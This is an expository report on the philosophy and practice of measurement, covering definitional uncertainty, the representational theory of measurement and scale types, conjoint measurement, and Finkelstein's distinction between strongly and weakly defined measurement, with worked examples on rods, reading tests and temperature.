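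In the comparison of chip lines, Dixson and colleagues ask whether the width of a line means the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some kind of average. A line 50 nm tall whose sides each lean inwards by half a degree is 0.9 nm wider at the bottom than at the top. Two methods that respond to different heights of such a line could therefore disagree by as much as the 0.8 nm difference between scanning electron microscopy and X-ray scattering, without either being at fault. When national metrology institutes compare results, they first try to agree on a definition and then correct each method's result to it. If they skipped this, part of the apparent dark uncertainty would be definitional, and looking for hidden errors in the instruments would not reduce that part.

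### Reading ability

The pupil's result of 578 was based on defining reading ability as the ability to understand unfamiliar prose on the day of the test. This definition leaves far more open than the rod's. Mari and colleagues ask several questions about definitions of this kind. Should the pupil be able to look things up on the internet, as people do when they read outside school? Is reading speed part of the ability? Are fluency in spelling and a feel for the parts of words part of reading ability, or causes of it? Does the ability include judging a text critically, or only following it? Does a blind pupil who uses a text-to-speech program read?

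A noisy room is a different kind of problem. Test makers ask for quiet conditions, so everybody agrees that a pupil who takes the test beside a building site is not showing the intended ability, and the school can move the pupil to another room. On the internet question, people do not agree on which ability the test is meant to measure.

One such question has become a public dispute in the United States. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, tests reading in the fourth, eighth and twelfth grades and reports results for groups of pupils, not individuals. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Katz, 2022) describes the argument over its new reading framework, the first real revision since 2009. Some want the test to explain obscure terms, because NAEP is supposed to assess comprehension and not what pupils already know about a passage's subject. Their opponents reply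 that coping with unfamiliar words and ideas is part of reading, so a score earned with such help is hard to interpret.

This matters more for survey averages than for individual scores. Suppose, on the publisher's scale from the earlier example, that a short glossary raises every pupil's score by 20 points. This is hard to detect for a single pupil, because the Rasch formula implies that a 20-question test measures the pupil's ability with a standard uncertainty of about 52 points. Averaging over a thousand pupils reduces that uncertainty to less than 2 points, but the average still shifts by 20 points because the glossary raises every score. Definitional uncertainty therefore makes up a larger share of the total in larger surveys, and is especially important in very large ones like NAEP.

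### A component or a lower bound

The VIM defines definitional uncertainty as a component of measurement uncertainty, which suggests a line in the budget that is combined with the others. But the note to the definition describes it as the minimum uncertainty that any measurement of the measurand can achieve, which suggests a limit outside the budget. Mari and colleagues call this an unresolved ambiguity, though they think the GUM clearly treats definitional uncertainty as a minimum. The GUM is less clear than that. Its passage on the sheet describes a minimum, but a diagram at the end of the same annex includes incomplete definition among the variances that add up to the total.

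The two readings are partly compatible. Because the budget adds squares, the total can never be smaller than any one component, so every component is a lower bound. But a lower bound need not be added to the budget. If definitional uncertainty is only a lower bound, the engineer could report the larger of 0.0058 mm and 0.0028 mm, and would write 0.0058 mm instead of 0.0064 mm. The two rules differ most, by 41 per cent, when the definition and the rest of the budget contribute equally.

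The rod's two uncertainties differ in kind, which is a good reason to hesitate before adding them. Mari distinguishes uncertainty of value from uncertainty of address. "The height of someone in this room is 1.80 m" is precise about the value but vague about whose height it is, and a better tape measure wouldn't make it less vague. The rod's 0.0028 mm is uncertainty of value and its 0.0058 mm is uncertainty of address. The GUM treats a standard uncertainty as describing the limits of what the measurer knows. But the engineer could map the whole face, know the length at every point almost perfectly, and still be left with 0.0058 mm, even with nothing more to find out about the rod.

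The 0.0058 mm describes how far apart two people's results may be if each chooses a place at random. This is useful to the supplier and the customer, who should add it to the rest of the uncertainty. It is less useful to someone who has to fit the rod into a slot, especially after the usual doubling for an expanded uncertainty. Twice 0.0058 mm is 0.0115 mm, a wider margin than the ±0.010 mm that covers every length on the face. The engineer would tell this person more by reporting the measurement uncertainty and the variation across the face separately, as 100.0144 mm ± 0.0057 mm at the middle of the face, with lengths elsewhere up to 0.010 mm more or less.

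The GUM can mostly avoid the question because it assumes that a measurand has essentially one value. The third edition of the VIM describes the GUM as treating definitional uncertainty as negligible beside the other components. Mari and colleagues, whose 2025 objection to "the true value" concerns the same assumption, add that most measurands in daily life have a definitional uncertainty above zero. They think metrologists should develop mathematics that can handle several values, rather than redefine those measurands to fit the existing statistics. That seems right for the rod, because its set of lengths is easy to state and a single standard deviation discards most of that information.

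In either case, somebody has to supply a number, and Mari and colleagues know of no general technique for doing so. Mari doubts that a reliable figure is possible in general, since the uncertainty comes from missing information, and asks whether this is a case of "uncertain uncertainty". JCGM's recommendation to measure in several places works for the sheet because one can list the places and reach all of them. With reading ability, nobody can list all the reasonable definitions or say how much weight each deserves. A publisher could try the test with and without a glossary and report the 20-point difference, but this would cover only the one ambiguity the publisher had thought of. The resulting figure is probably too small, which makes it doubtful both as a lower bound and as a component.

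### What a narrower definition costs

Definitional uncertainty comes from missing detail, so the natural remedy is to add detail. Mari and colleagues consider four definitions of a sheet's thickness, and compare how much each leaves unspecified with the extent to which other people can use the result.

| Definition of the measurand | What it leaves open | Use of the result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
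| The thickness of the sheet | Differences from place to place, and the conditions | Some, if the spread is acceptable |
| Whatever thickness the instrument meets, in whatever conditions | Nothing | None |
| The average thickness over the whole sheet, in stated conditions | Parts of the sheet that the sample missed, and anything unstated about the conditions | Good, if the conditions hold or one can correct for them |
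| The thickness at a stated point, in stated conditions | How exactly the point and the conditions are stated | Good, on the same terms |

The second row shows that a definitional uncertainty of zero is easy to get but useless. If the measurand is whatever the micrometer happens to measure, the reading can't be of the wrong quantity, but it also gives no information about the sheet's thickness tomorrow or ten centimetres to the left.

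The last row has a drawback too. The thickness at a marked point is a poor guide to whether the sheet will tear, which depends on its thinnest place. Similarly, the engineer could bring the uncertainty back to 0.0028 mm by defining the rod's length as the length at the middle of the face. But if the rod has to slide between two flat jaws set 100.020 mm apart, it will seem to fit if judged by its length at the middle, and its longer edge will stop it. For this purpose, the right definition is the greatest length over the face. It is just as precise, but someone who wanted only a small uncertainty would have no reason to choose it over the length at the middle.

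In physics, a narrower definition often remains useful because one can calculate values for other conditions. Few people use a steel rod at exactly 20 °C, but since the expansion of steel is known, an engineer can calculate its length at 5 °C from its length at 20 °C with very little loss of accuracy. A publisher can likewise define reading ability narrowly, as a pupil's ability to answer questions on short printed passages, alone, in silence, in 40 minutes and without a dictionary. That removes most of the open questions, and different examiners will get similar results. But parents and teachers want to know how the child will manage with a textbook, a contract or a website, and there is no formula for calculating that from the test result. Psychologists discuss this gap as a question of validity.

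Changing a definition also breaks the link with earlier results. Katz points out that NAEP's governing board has described its new framework in two ways that may not be consistent. In one place the board says the purpose is to keep the test a useful measure of reading comprehension, which suggests a better instrument for the same measurand. Old and new scores might then be comparable after some statistical adjustment. Elsewhere the board says it aims to "expand the construct of reading". If that means a new measurand, comparing the scores would be like asking whether three inches is the same amount as three pounds. A rise or fall in scores after the change would not show whether children were reading better or worse.

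## What the numbers may represent: scales and the representational theory

Even when everyone agrees on the measurand, some arithmetic on the results makes no sense. Water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, although 60 is twice 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. But a 60 mm rod is twice as long as a 30 mm rod, whether both are measured in millimetres or inches. The representational theory of measurement accounts for this difference by treating measurement as matching relations between objects, such as one rod being longer than another, with relations between numbers.

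In 1887 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked under what conditions numbers can express relations between real objects, and in 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder proved the central theorem for magnitudes such as length. From the 1950s the philosopher Patrick Suppes, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and others developed a general theory. The engineer Ludwik Finkelstein later drew on it for his own definition of measurement. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe the theory as partly a response to the physicists and philosophers who had decided by the 1940s that psychologists had no adequate basis for measuring anything.

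### How rods get their numbers

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) starts from relational systems, each of which is a set of things together with some relations among them. In an empirical relational system the things are objects, such as rods, people or sounds, and in a numerical one they are numbers.

Take a collection of straight rods. Anyone can compare two of them by laying them side by side with one end flush and seeing which sticks out at the other end. Anyone can also join two rods by laying them end to end in a line. The matching numerical system is the positive numbers, with "at least as great as" and addition. To measure length is then to find a function f that gives every rod a number so that

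f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

where a ∘ b stands for a and b laid end to end. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism. It may give two rods the same number, as it should if they are equally long.

Such a function exists only if the rods behave in certain ways. Luce and Suppes list conditions that one can check on the rods before assigning them numbers.

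| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Order | Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other; if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c |
| Commutativity | a joined to b is as long as b joined to a |
| Associativity | Joining a and b first and then adding c gives the same length as joining b and c first and then adding a |
| Monotonicity | a is at least as long as b exactly when a joined to c is at least as long as b joined to c |
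| Positivity | Two copies of a rod end to end are longer than one |

The proof needs two more conditions. Enough copies of any rod, however short, must together be longer than any other rod. Whenever one rod is longer than another, there must also be a third rod short enough to fit inside the difference.

Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, outlines how comparing rods yields numbers for their lengths. Any rod e can serve as the unit. If ten copies of rod x, laid end to end, reach further than 27 copies of e but not as far as 28, then x is between 2.7 and 2.8 units long. If a hundred copies of x reach between 271 and 272 copies of e, the bounds narrow to 2.71 and 2.72. As the number of copies grows, the bounds close in on a single number. A ruler is a shortcut, because its marks show where each copy of the unit ends.

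The only free choice in this procedure is the rod e. Starting with a rod half as long doubles every number. Hölder's theorem implies that any two functions that satisfy both equations differ only by a constant factor, which is the uniqueness condition.

Some other ways of combining things don't meet the conditions. Pouring water at 60 °C into more water at 60 °C gives a mixture at 60 °C, which breaks positivity, so no temperature scale can make pouring together correspond to addition. Mixing volumes can break monotonicity. Mixing 50 ml of water with 50 ml of water gives 100 ml, but mixing 50 ml of alcohol with 50 ml of water gives only about 96 ml, so equal volumes mixed with the same third volume can give unequal results. Volumes do add if the two flasks are placed side by side without mixing their contents. Whether a property is additive depends on how the objects are combined.

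Even for rods, addition is partly a choice. If each length x in metres is replaced with 2ˣ, rods of 1, 2 and 3 metres get the numbers 2, 4 and 8. Longer rods still have larger numbers, but joining the first two rods now corresponds to multiplying their numbers, since 2 × 4 = 8. Suppes (2009) points out in *Measurement Theory and Engineering* that mathematics gives no reason to prefer the additive version to the multiplicative one, so people add lengths for convenience.

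### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether human sensation was measurable. After seven years they still disagreed. One member held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what adding two sensations meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that addition is only one basis for measurement, which he defined very broadly. He sorted scales by their admissible transformations, the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information they carry.

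| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts | these are different players | this player is higher than that one |
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | topaz (8) is harder than quartz (7) | topaz is one seventh harder than quartz |
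| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a above zero | Celsius temperature | today's rise was twice yesterday's | today is twice as hot as yesterday |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a above zero | length, mass | this rod is twice as long as that one | this rod's length is 5 |

Suppes adds a fifth type, the absolute scale, for counting. Choosing a different unit cannot change the number of people in a room, so the only admissible transformation of an absolute scale is the one that leaves the numbers unchanged.

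The last two columns of the table follow from a rule that Suppes states explicitly. A statement containing numbers is empirically meaningful only if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. On an interval scale, for example, the difference between two values x and y becomes

(ax + b) − (ay + b) = a(x − y)

so b drops out, and in a ratio of two differences a drops out as well. The ratio of the values themselves becomes (ax + b)/(ay + b), which still depends on b. On a ratio scale b is zero, so the ratio is just x/y whatever the unit.

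Suppose the highest temperature was 20 °C yesterday and is 22 °C today, and the forecast for tomorrow is 26 °C. The ratio of today's temperature to yesterday's is 1.10 in Celsius and 1.05 in Fahrenheit. Tomorrow's rise is twice today's on both scales, 4 degrees against 2 in Celsius and 7.2 against 3.6 in Fahrenheit. Comparisons of averages also stay the same on an interval scale, because converting the values and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then converting. If Oslo's average July temperature was higher than Bergen's in Celsius, it was also higher in Fahrenheit.

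A scale's type depends on the relations the measurer uses, and the same property can have scales of several types. Temperature in kelvins is on a ratio scale because its zero is a physical limit. In *Outline of a general model of measurement*, Frigerio, Giordani and Mari describe two ways of using the same balance. If the reference weights are a row of objects ordered from lightest to heaviest, the balance gives only an object's place in that order. If the reference weights are all equally heavy, one can count how many it takes to balance the object, and the result is on a ratio scale.

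The reading test is an odd case. In the Rasch formula the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, so one can add the same constant to both without changing any prediction. If the formula holds, the pupil's 578 is on an interval scale, and a pupil who scores 578 is not twice as able as one who scores 289. But one can rewrite the formula with A = e^a for ability and D = e^d for difficulty:

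chance of a right answer = A / (A + D)

The predictions are identical, and the scale is now a ratio scale, because multiplying every A and D by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. A person with twice another's A has twice the odds of answering any given question correctly and scores 69 points higher on the publisher's scale. As with the rods, either form can be used. Both assume that the Rasch formula is true, and psychologists dispute whether attributes such as reading ability are quantities at all.

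### An average that reverses

Suppose two diners rate two restaurants from 1 to 5. Restaurant A gets a 1 and a 5, and restaurant B gets a 2 and a 3. The diners have agreed only on the order of the grades, with 5 the best, so the scale is ordinal and any relabelling that keeps the order is admissible. Changing 2 to 4 and 3 to 4.5 keeps the order, but it raises B's mean from 2.5 to 4.25 while A's stays at 3, so B now has the higher mean.

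| | Original ratings | Mean | Relabelled ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 1 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| Restaurant B | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 4 and 4.5 | 4.25 |

Restaurant A has the higher mean on the original labels and restaurant B on the new ones, although neither diner has changed an opinion. The new spacing is plausible. If 1 stands for "made me ill", 2 for "dull", 3 for "decent" and 5 for "superb", many people would put the biggest gap between 1 and 2. Which mean is higher depends on the sizes of the gaps, and the diners gave no information about those.

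A much smaller change would also have reversed the result. Restaurant B has the higher mean as soon as its two labels add up to more than 6, which happens if 2 becomes 2.5 and 3 becomes 3.6. Some comparisons, however, hold under every relabelling that keeps the grades in order. A third restaurant with ratings of 2 and 5 will always have a higher mean than restaurant B, because the two tie on the lower rating and 5 is above 3. In general, one can put each restaurant's ratings in order and compare them place by place. If one restaurant's rating is never lower and is higher in at least one place, its mean will always be higher.

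Stevens lists the median, the middle rating, as a permissible statistic for ordinal scales, but it doesn't help here because the usual median of two ratings is their mean. With three ratings, the median is one of the grades the diners actually gave, so relabelling the grades in the same order cannot reverse a comparison of medians. Dividing ordinal scores can also give results that depend on which numbers are assigned. In an example from Suppes, a seven-year-old scores 3 on a test whose scores have only ordinal meaning, and a twelve-year-old scores 7. Score divided by age is 0.43 for the younger child and 0.58 for the older. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the order of the scores but raises the younger child's figure to 0.86, above the older child's.

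Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, they should not calculate means from them. But he did not want to ban the practice, which he believed often led to fruitful results. He wrote that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Statisticians have objected to using scale types to restrict which calculations people do. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software had adopted Stevens's terms while ignoring decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. The restaurant example supports a middle course, in which a researcher with a rough idea of the spacing tries several plausible spacings and sees whether the conclusion changes.

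### Attributes that cannot be joined

Nobody can lay two sensations of loudness end to end. Stevens thought people exaggerated the importance of this limitation, and noted that with three suitable balances one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced conjoint measurement, a general method for measuring without combining objects. It applies when two attributes jointly affect a third that can at least be ordered.

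The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. Suppose an experimenter has a cylinder of gas closed by a piston, three water baths to stand it in and three weights to put on the piston, but no thermometer or pressure gauge. The baths happen to be at 27, 57 and 90 °C, and the weights bring the gas to 1.00, 1.10 and 1.21 atmospheres. The volumes, in litres, are as follows.

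| | Light weight | Medium weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool bath | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Warm bath | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Hot bath | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The experimenter uses only the order of the volumes, including ties. The warm bath with the medium weight gives the same volume as the cool bath with the light weight, so the step from cool to warm offsets the step from light to medium. The other ties likewise show that every step between neighbouring baths offsets every step between neighbouring weights. The experimenter can therefore score the baths 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to hottest, and the weights 3, 2 and 1 from lightest to heaviest. Adding the two scores for each cell gives sums from 2 to 6, in the same order as the volumes and with the same ties.

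These scores form two interval scales with a common unit. One can move the zero of either scale freely, but rescaling one requires rescaling the other by the same factor. The bath scores rise with the logarithm of the baths' temperatures, which are 300, 330 and 363 kelvins, each 1.1 times the one before. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum of two scores into the physicist's quotient of temperature and pressure. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that some physical attributes allow both methods. One can measure mass, for example, by putting objects together in a pan, or conjointly, through the effects of an object's material and volume.

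The conditions for conjoint measurement can fail. The most basic is independence, which requires that if one bath gives a larger volume than another under one weight, it does so under every weight. Suppes gives the example of judging people's capacity for leadership from their technical knowledge and their charisma. Charisma may make people who know their subject better leaders but make people who know nothing worse ones, because others will follow them. If so, no scores for knowledge and charisma will add up to the judgements. Psychologists can therefore check their numbers by testing for independence, which doesn't require joining anything.

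### Instruments and error

Real comparisons can violate even the condition on order. Suppose an observer who can't see differences below 0.1 mm compares three rods of 100.00, 100.07 and 100.14 mm. The first and second rods look equally long, as do the second and third, but the third looks longer than the first. The function f would have to give all three rods the same number and also give the third a larger number than the first. The philosopher Wolff notes that uncertainty and error receive little attention in the theory, and Suppes calls this a widespread complaint.

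Suppes's own repair uses two numbers per object instead of one. An object that is heavier than 1.9 g of standard weights and lighter than 2.0 g gets 1.9 as its lower measure and 2.0 as its upper. Two objects count as equal if they fall in the same interval, which rules out the contradiction with the rods. Two such objects together must weigh between 3.8 and 4.0 g, and weighing them together shows which half of that range they are in. Suppes sees little scientific sense in assuming a probability distribution inside the interval, which the GUM does when it turns limits of ±1 °C into a standard uncertainty of 0.58 °C. His approach needs fewer assumptions, but it offers no way to combine the limits with the scatter of repeated readings. It also treats the standard weights as exact, which leaves out the calibration uncertainty that made up half of the rod's budget.

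Frigerio and colleagues object more broadly that the theory's conditions are both too strong and too weak. They are too strong because a real box of rods has a shortest rod, and two rods can differ by less than its length, so no rod in the box fits within the difference. Suppes answers this objection with a version of the theory for finite sets of equally spaced objects, such as a box of standard weights. The conditions are too weak because one can represent almost any relation numerically. For example, one could number the people in an office at random and define a relation between numbers that holds between 7 and 12 whenever person 7 admires person 12. The numbers would then represent who admires whom, but nobody would have measured admiration. Suppes and Zinnes had foreseen this problem and required an "appropriately chosen" numerical system with simple, familiar relations, though they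 admitted that they could not say precisely which relations qualify.

The most serious objection is that the theory seems to require people to observe the relations between objects before they measure anything. This works for rods, but hardly for temperature. Nobody can see that the step from 20 to 30 °C equals the step from 70 to 80 °C. People established such equalities by watching a liquid expand, and the physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different liquids do not expand in proportion to one another. Water even contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so a water thermometer would put some temperatures in the wrong order. Frigerio and colleagues conclude that objects acquire their relations by interacting with an instrument. They think physical metrologists rarely use the theory because it leaves out how people design and calibrate instruments. Neither the VIM nor the GUM mentions the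 theory.

Its defenders reply that it was never a theory of measuring processes. Baccelli holds that it concerns measurability, and cites a theorem by Theodore Alper and Louis Narens on why scientists use so few types of scale. The theorem covers scales on a continuum where no point is special and where fixing a few values fixes all the rest. Every such scale is a ratio scale, an interval scale or a hybrid in which one can shift the zero freely but stretch the unit only by certain factors, such as powers of two. No known measuring procedure gives a hybrid scale, so the theorem can't be describing measuring procedures. Heilmann (2014), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, similarly treats the theory as a library of theorems that help people form concepts. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, accepts that calibration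 and error are not an integral part of the theory, and says its purpose is to encode empirical findings so that others can recover them from the numbers.

This reply gives up a claim made by the founders, whose standard work, *Foundations of Measurement*, equates the way of constructing the numbers with the measurement procedure in its first volume, as Baccelli acknowledges. Still, the reply is right about the theorems, which have the form "if the objects stand in these relations, then these statements about the numbers are meaningful". Whether the objects do stand in those relations has to be established with instruments and uncertainty budgets. Anyone can check this for rods by laying them side by side. But nobody can tell which of two pupils reads better without giving them something to read, and two sound tests may rank the same pupils differently. The theory can then supply a scale for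 either ranking, but no reason to prefer one.

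## Widely, strongly and weakly defined measurement

The representational theory shows when numbers can stand for relations between objects, but people still have to find out which relations hold. Ludwik Finkelstein, an engineer at City University in London, adopted the theory and added conditions on how they do this. He wanted a definition that would cover psychology, economics and sociology as well as physics, while admitting that measurements in those fields are usually weaker. *Weakly Defined Measurements*, his paper for a 2002 symposium in Cracow, proposed a wide definition of measurement and divided everything it covers into strong and weak. He published the distinction in a 2003 journal article, *Widely, strongly and weakly defined measurement*, and was still writing about it in 2009.

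### The wide definition

In the wide sense, measurement is the "empirical, objective assignment of symbols to attributes of objects and events" so that the symbols describe the attributes. An attribute is a property, so measuring length, for example, requires a concept of length as something that many objects have in different amounts.

"Describe" has the same meaning as in the representational theory, where the relations between the symbols must match the relations between the instances of the property. The numbers on football shirts, which Stevens accepted as a nominal scale, do not meet this condition because they only identify players. Finkelstein holds that measurement is more than naming.

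The symbols need not be numbers. Ferris (2004), in *A new definition of measurement*, collected Finkelstein's successive definitions. Those from the 1970s mention only numbers, but one from 1990 adds "or other symbols", which lets classification count as measurement. Finkelstein's example is sorting a population by first language. People with the same first language get the same label, and researchers can then compare the incomes of the groups. They can report the most common language, but not an average one. Finkelstein adds that objective criteria can even give a distance between languages, with Polish close to Slovak, further from Russian, further again from German and furthest from Arabic. The VIM is stricter. Since its third edition, it has accepted properties that can only be ordered, but it still excludes mere classification, as Mari notes in *A quest for the definition of measurement*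 (2013).

An assignment is objective if the result does not depend, within the limits of error, on who makes it. A test with fixed answers meets this condition easily. Anyone who marks the pupil's reading test will count 13 right answers, even a marker who thinks the questions have little to do with reading.

"Empirical" covers two conditions. The result must come from observation, so a thought experiment is not a measurement. The concept of the property must also rest on relations that people can establish by observation, not on convention. Most of the cases Finkelstein excludes fail the second condition.

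Finkelstein claims that wide measurement has the practical advantages of physical measurement, because its results avoid the vagueness of ordinary language and are indisputable. This is true of the 13 right answers, but much less true of the conclusion that this pupil reads better than another, which is what a school wants to know.

### Strong and weak

Finkelstein treats physics as the model for all other measurement. Strongly defined measurement follows that model by having precisely defined operations, producing real numbers that can be added, and belonging to a well-formed theory of a broad domain. Measuring the length of a rod meets all three requirements. The engineer's procedure specifies the instrument, the calibration and the temperature, and the lengths of rods can be added. Physics connects a rod's length with its volume, density and thermal expansion, and with the time light takes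 to travel along it, so a seriously wrong length would soon cause contradictions elsewhere.

Weakly defined measurement is wide measurement that lacks at least one of these characteristics. Every wide measurement is therefore either strong or weak, and measuring a rod is as much a wide measurement as testing a pupil. Finkelstein is not consistent about this, since *Problems of Widely-Defined Measurement* (Finkelstein, 2008) contrasts measurement in the wide sense with measurement in physics, as if the two did not overlap.

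According to the 2002 paper, a weak measurement has one or more of four features. The concept of the property may be unclear. The empirical relations that the symbols represent may be significantly uncertain. The symbols may have few relations defined on them, as when they can be ordered but the differences between them have no meaning. The result may lack an adequate theory connecting it with other measurements in the same field.

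An unclear concept is only one item on this list, so a weakly defined measurement is not the same as measuring a weakly defined thing. "The length of the rod" is incompletely defined when one end face is tilted, but measuring it is still strong measurement. Scratching one mineral with another is weak measurement, even though the concept of a scratch is clear.

The requirement about addition can be read in several ways. Any two real numbers can be added, so if the requirement is taken literally, even a 7 and an 8 on a scale that has only an order would meet it. If it means that the property must add up when objects are combined, temperature fails, as the example of mixing hot water showed. Finkelstein cannot have meant this, since temperature is his example of a vague concept that became strongly measurable.

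According to Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus saw that adding tepid liquid to tepid liquid makes nothing hotter because the heat is spread through a larger volume, and that the warmth of a single body can still increase by amounts that add. Heating water from 20 to 30 °C and then from 30 to 50 °C raises its temperature by 10 + 20 = 30 degrees. If strong measurement requires only that differences add in this way, measurement of temperature is strongly defined and measurement on a scale with only an order is weakly defined, which seems to be the result Finkelstein wanted. However, his papers of 2004 and 2008 require only "representation by numbers", which no longer separates the two.

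### Intelligence, loudness and hardness

Finkelstein's main examples of weakly defined measurement are weak for different reasons. He does not grade them feature by feature, so the grades below are this report's, and some are open to argument.

| Feature of weak measurement | Intelligence scores | Loudness judgements | Mohs hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear concept | Yes: psychologists disagree about what intelligence is | Partly: "louder" is a familiar idea, but hard to pin down as a quantity | Hardly: one mineral scratches another |
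| Uncertain relations | Yes: the order of two people can depend on the test | Yes: the same listener judges differently on different occasions | Hardly: repeated scratch tests mostly agree |
| Few relations among the symbols | Yes: order only | Partly: a direct comparison gives only "louder" or "equally loud" | Yes: order only |
| No adequate theory | Yes | Partly: loudness rises with sound pressure, but models of the response are uncertain | Yes |

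Finkelstein counts intelligence testing as measurement because it is objective and empirical. But he thinks nobody can be certain what the tests measure, which may be only the ability to do well on tests of the same form. *Measurement in Soft Systems* (Finkelstein, 2004) adds that the scores should rank people in the same order as a theory of intelligence would. Often this cannot be checked, because the test is the only source of the ranking.

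He also regards the scores as ordinal, so a person who scores 120 is not 20 per cent more intelligent than one who scores 100. The way publishers produce the scores supports this view. They usually fit the results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 120 then means doing better than about 91 per cent of people, and a score of 100 means doing better than half, so the scores show a person's rank rather than an amount of intelligence.

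His claim that intelligence scores cannot be related with confidence to other measurements is more disputable, because the scores predict school results fairly well. But his standard is a relation like force = mass × acceleration, in which any two quantities determine the third. The correlation with school results falls far short of that standard, since many pupils with the same score get very different grades.

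The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Corundum is at 9, but diamond is several times as hard as corundum in tests that press a point into the surface. Finkelstein lists scratch, penetration and rebound hardness as recognised kinds, with no adequate theory to relate them. Engineers convert one kind of hardness number into another with tables that hold only for particular metals.

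Weak measurement occurs in the physical sciences as well as the human sciences. Hardness, for example, is a physical property of stone or steel. People can test it in a laboratory as often as they like, but the results connect poorly with the rest of physics.

### Where the uncertainty lies

Finkelstein argues that the uncertainty of weak measurement differs in kind from that of strong measurement. His argument rests on the two parts of a representation, the relations between objects and the mapping that gives each object a symbol. In strong measurement, a well-founded theory defines the relations, as geometry defines what it means for one rod to be longer than another. All the uncertainty is then in the mapping, which may be slightly wrong because the readings scatter or the calibration is off. An uncertainty budget lists errors of this sort. In weak measurement, people must also establish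 the relations by observation, so they can be wrong about what the symbols should represent even when they assign the symbols correctly.

Suppose a listener compares tones A and B a hundred times and judges A louder 60 times. A researcher who accepts any clear majority will record A as louder, but one who requires 75 per cent will record the tones as equally loud. More trials reduce the standard uncertainty of the percentage, from 5 points after a hundred comparisons to half a point after ten thousand, but they do not show which rule is right. An observer who cannot see a difference of 0.07 mm between two rods can use a microscope, but no better instrument exists for loudness, because the researchers are trying to measure the listener's judgement. A sound level meter measures the pressure of the sound, not how loud it seems.

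This is a real difference, but it does not separate weak measurement from strong. Mohs hardness is a weak measurement, yet there is little doubt about which of two minerals scratches the other. Strong measurement can also have uncertain relations. The rod with the tilted face, whose edges are 100.004 and 100.024 mm long, is shorter at one edge and longer at the other than a square-ended rod 100.018 mm long, so neither rod is longer until someone defines length more closely.

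The engineer can remove that doubt with a better definition, and acousticians have done something similar for loudness. Their standard curves of equal loudness are based on the averaged judgements of many young listeners with normal hearing. The averages are stable enough to use as a reference, but they describe a standard listener and may not closely fit any actual person.

Finkelstein concedes that physicists also first arrived at their theories by observation, so the relations in strong measurement are empirical too. They are safer because many other results depend on them. If researchers put tones A and B in the wrong order, no result beyond the listener's own answers would be affected. His claim holds where a judgement or a test is the only evidence for the relation, as with loudness and, in his view, intelligence, but not for everything he calls weak.

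### Systems that nobody can take apart

Finkelstein gives several reasons why measurement in some fields has stayed weakly defined. He calls a system soft if there is no adequately complete and tested theory of it. Much of what psychology, sociology and economics study is soft in this sense. Physicists learned what temperature is partly by isolating bodies and heating them, but nobody can halt an economy or remove one industry from it to see what changes. Economists have to observe the whole system while it runs and estimate the rest from a model. The model is hard to test, and Finkelstein notes that economists often have to adjust it to suit their statistical techniques.

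Doctors face the same difficulty when a property exists only in a living body. To measure how strongly a patient responds to insulin, for example, they may inject glucose, take blood samples over several hours and fit the results to a model of how the body handles sugar. People, unlike steel rods, also change when tested. A pupil who retakes the reading test has already seen the questions. Finkelstein nevertheless thinks psychology and social science contain enough statistical regularity to support measurement in the wide sense.

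A social quantity can come close to the strong model, as national income does. Finkelstein says its definition rests on a reasonably complete economic theory. Statisticians can calculate it from what people earn, from what they spend or from what industries produce, and the three totals should agree. The amounts can also be added together. But the statistics leave out the black economy and unpaid work, and the unit is money, whose value changes.

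Suppose a country produces the same amount two years running, worth 100 billion pesos each year, and the exchange rate goes from 20 to 25 pesos to the dollar. In dollars, its income has fallen from 5 billion to 4 billion. Comparing years within one country requires a price index, which depends on how much weight each product gets. If bread doubles in price and telephones halve, prices have risen by 70 per cent for a household that spent 80 per cent of its money on bread and the rest on telephones. They have fallen by 20 per cent for a household that spent 80 per cent on telephones and the rest on bread.

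Finkelstein says that the human choices in a price index make the result less objective. Neither this loss of objectivity nor the unstable unit matches any of the four features on his list.

### What he leaves out

The wide definition excludes some numbers that look like measurements. The clearest example is the industrial classification code that a statistical office gives each company for its line of business. Different clerks, working from observed facts about a company, will give it the same code, but Finkelstein does not count the codes as measurements because the system groups industries by convention rather than observation. He does accept biological classification, which he thinks rests on observable relations between organisms.

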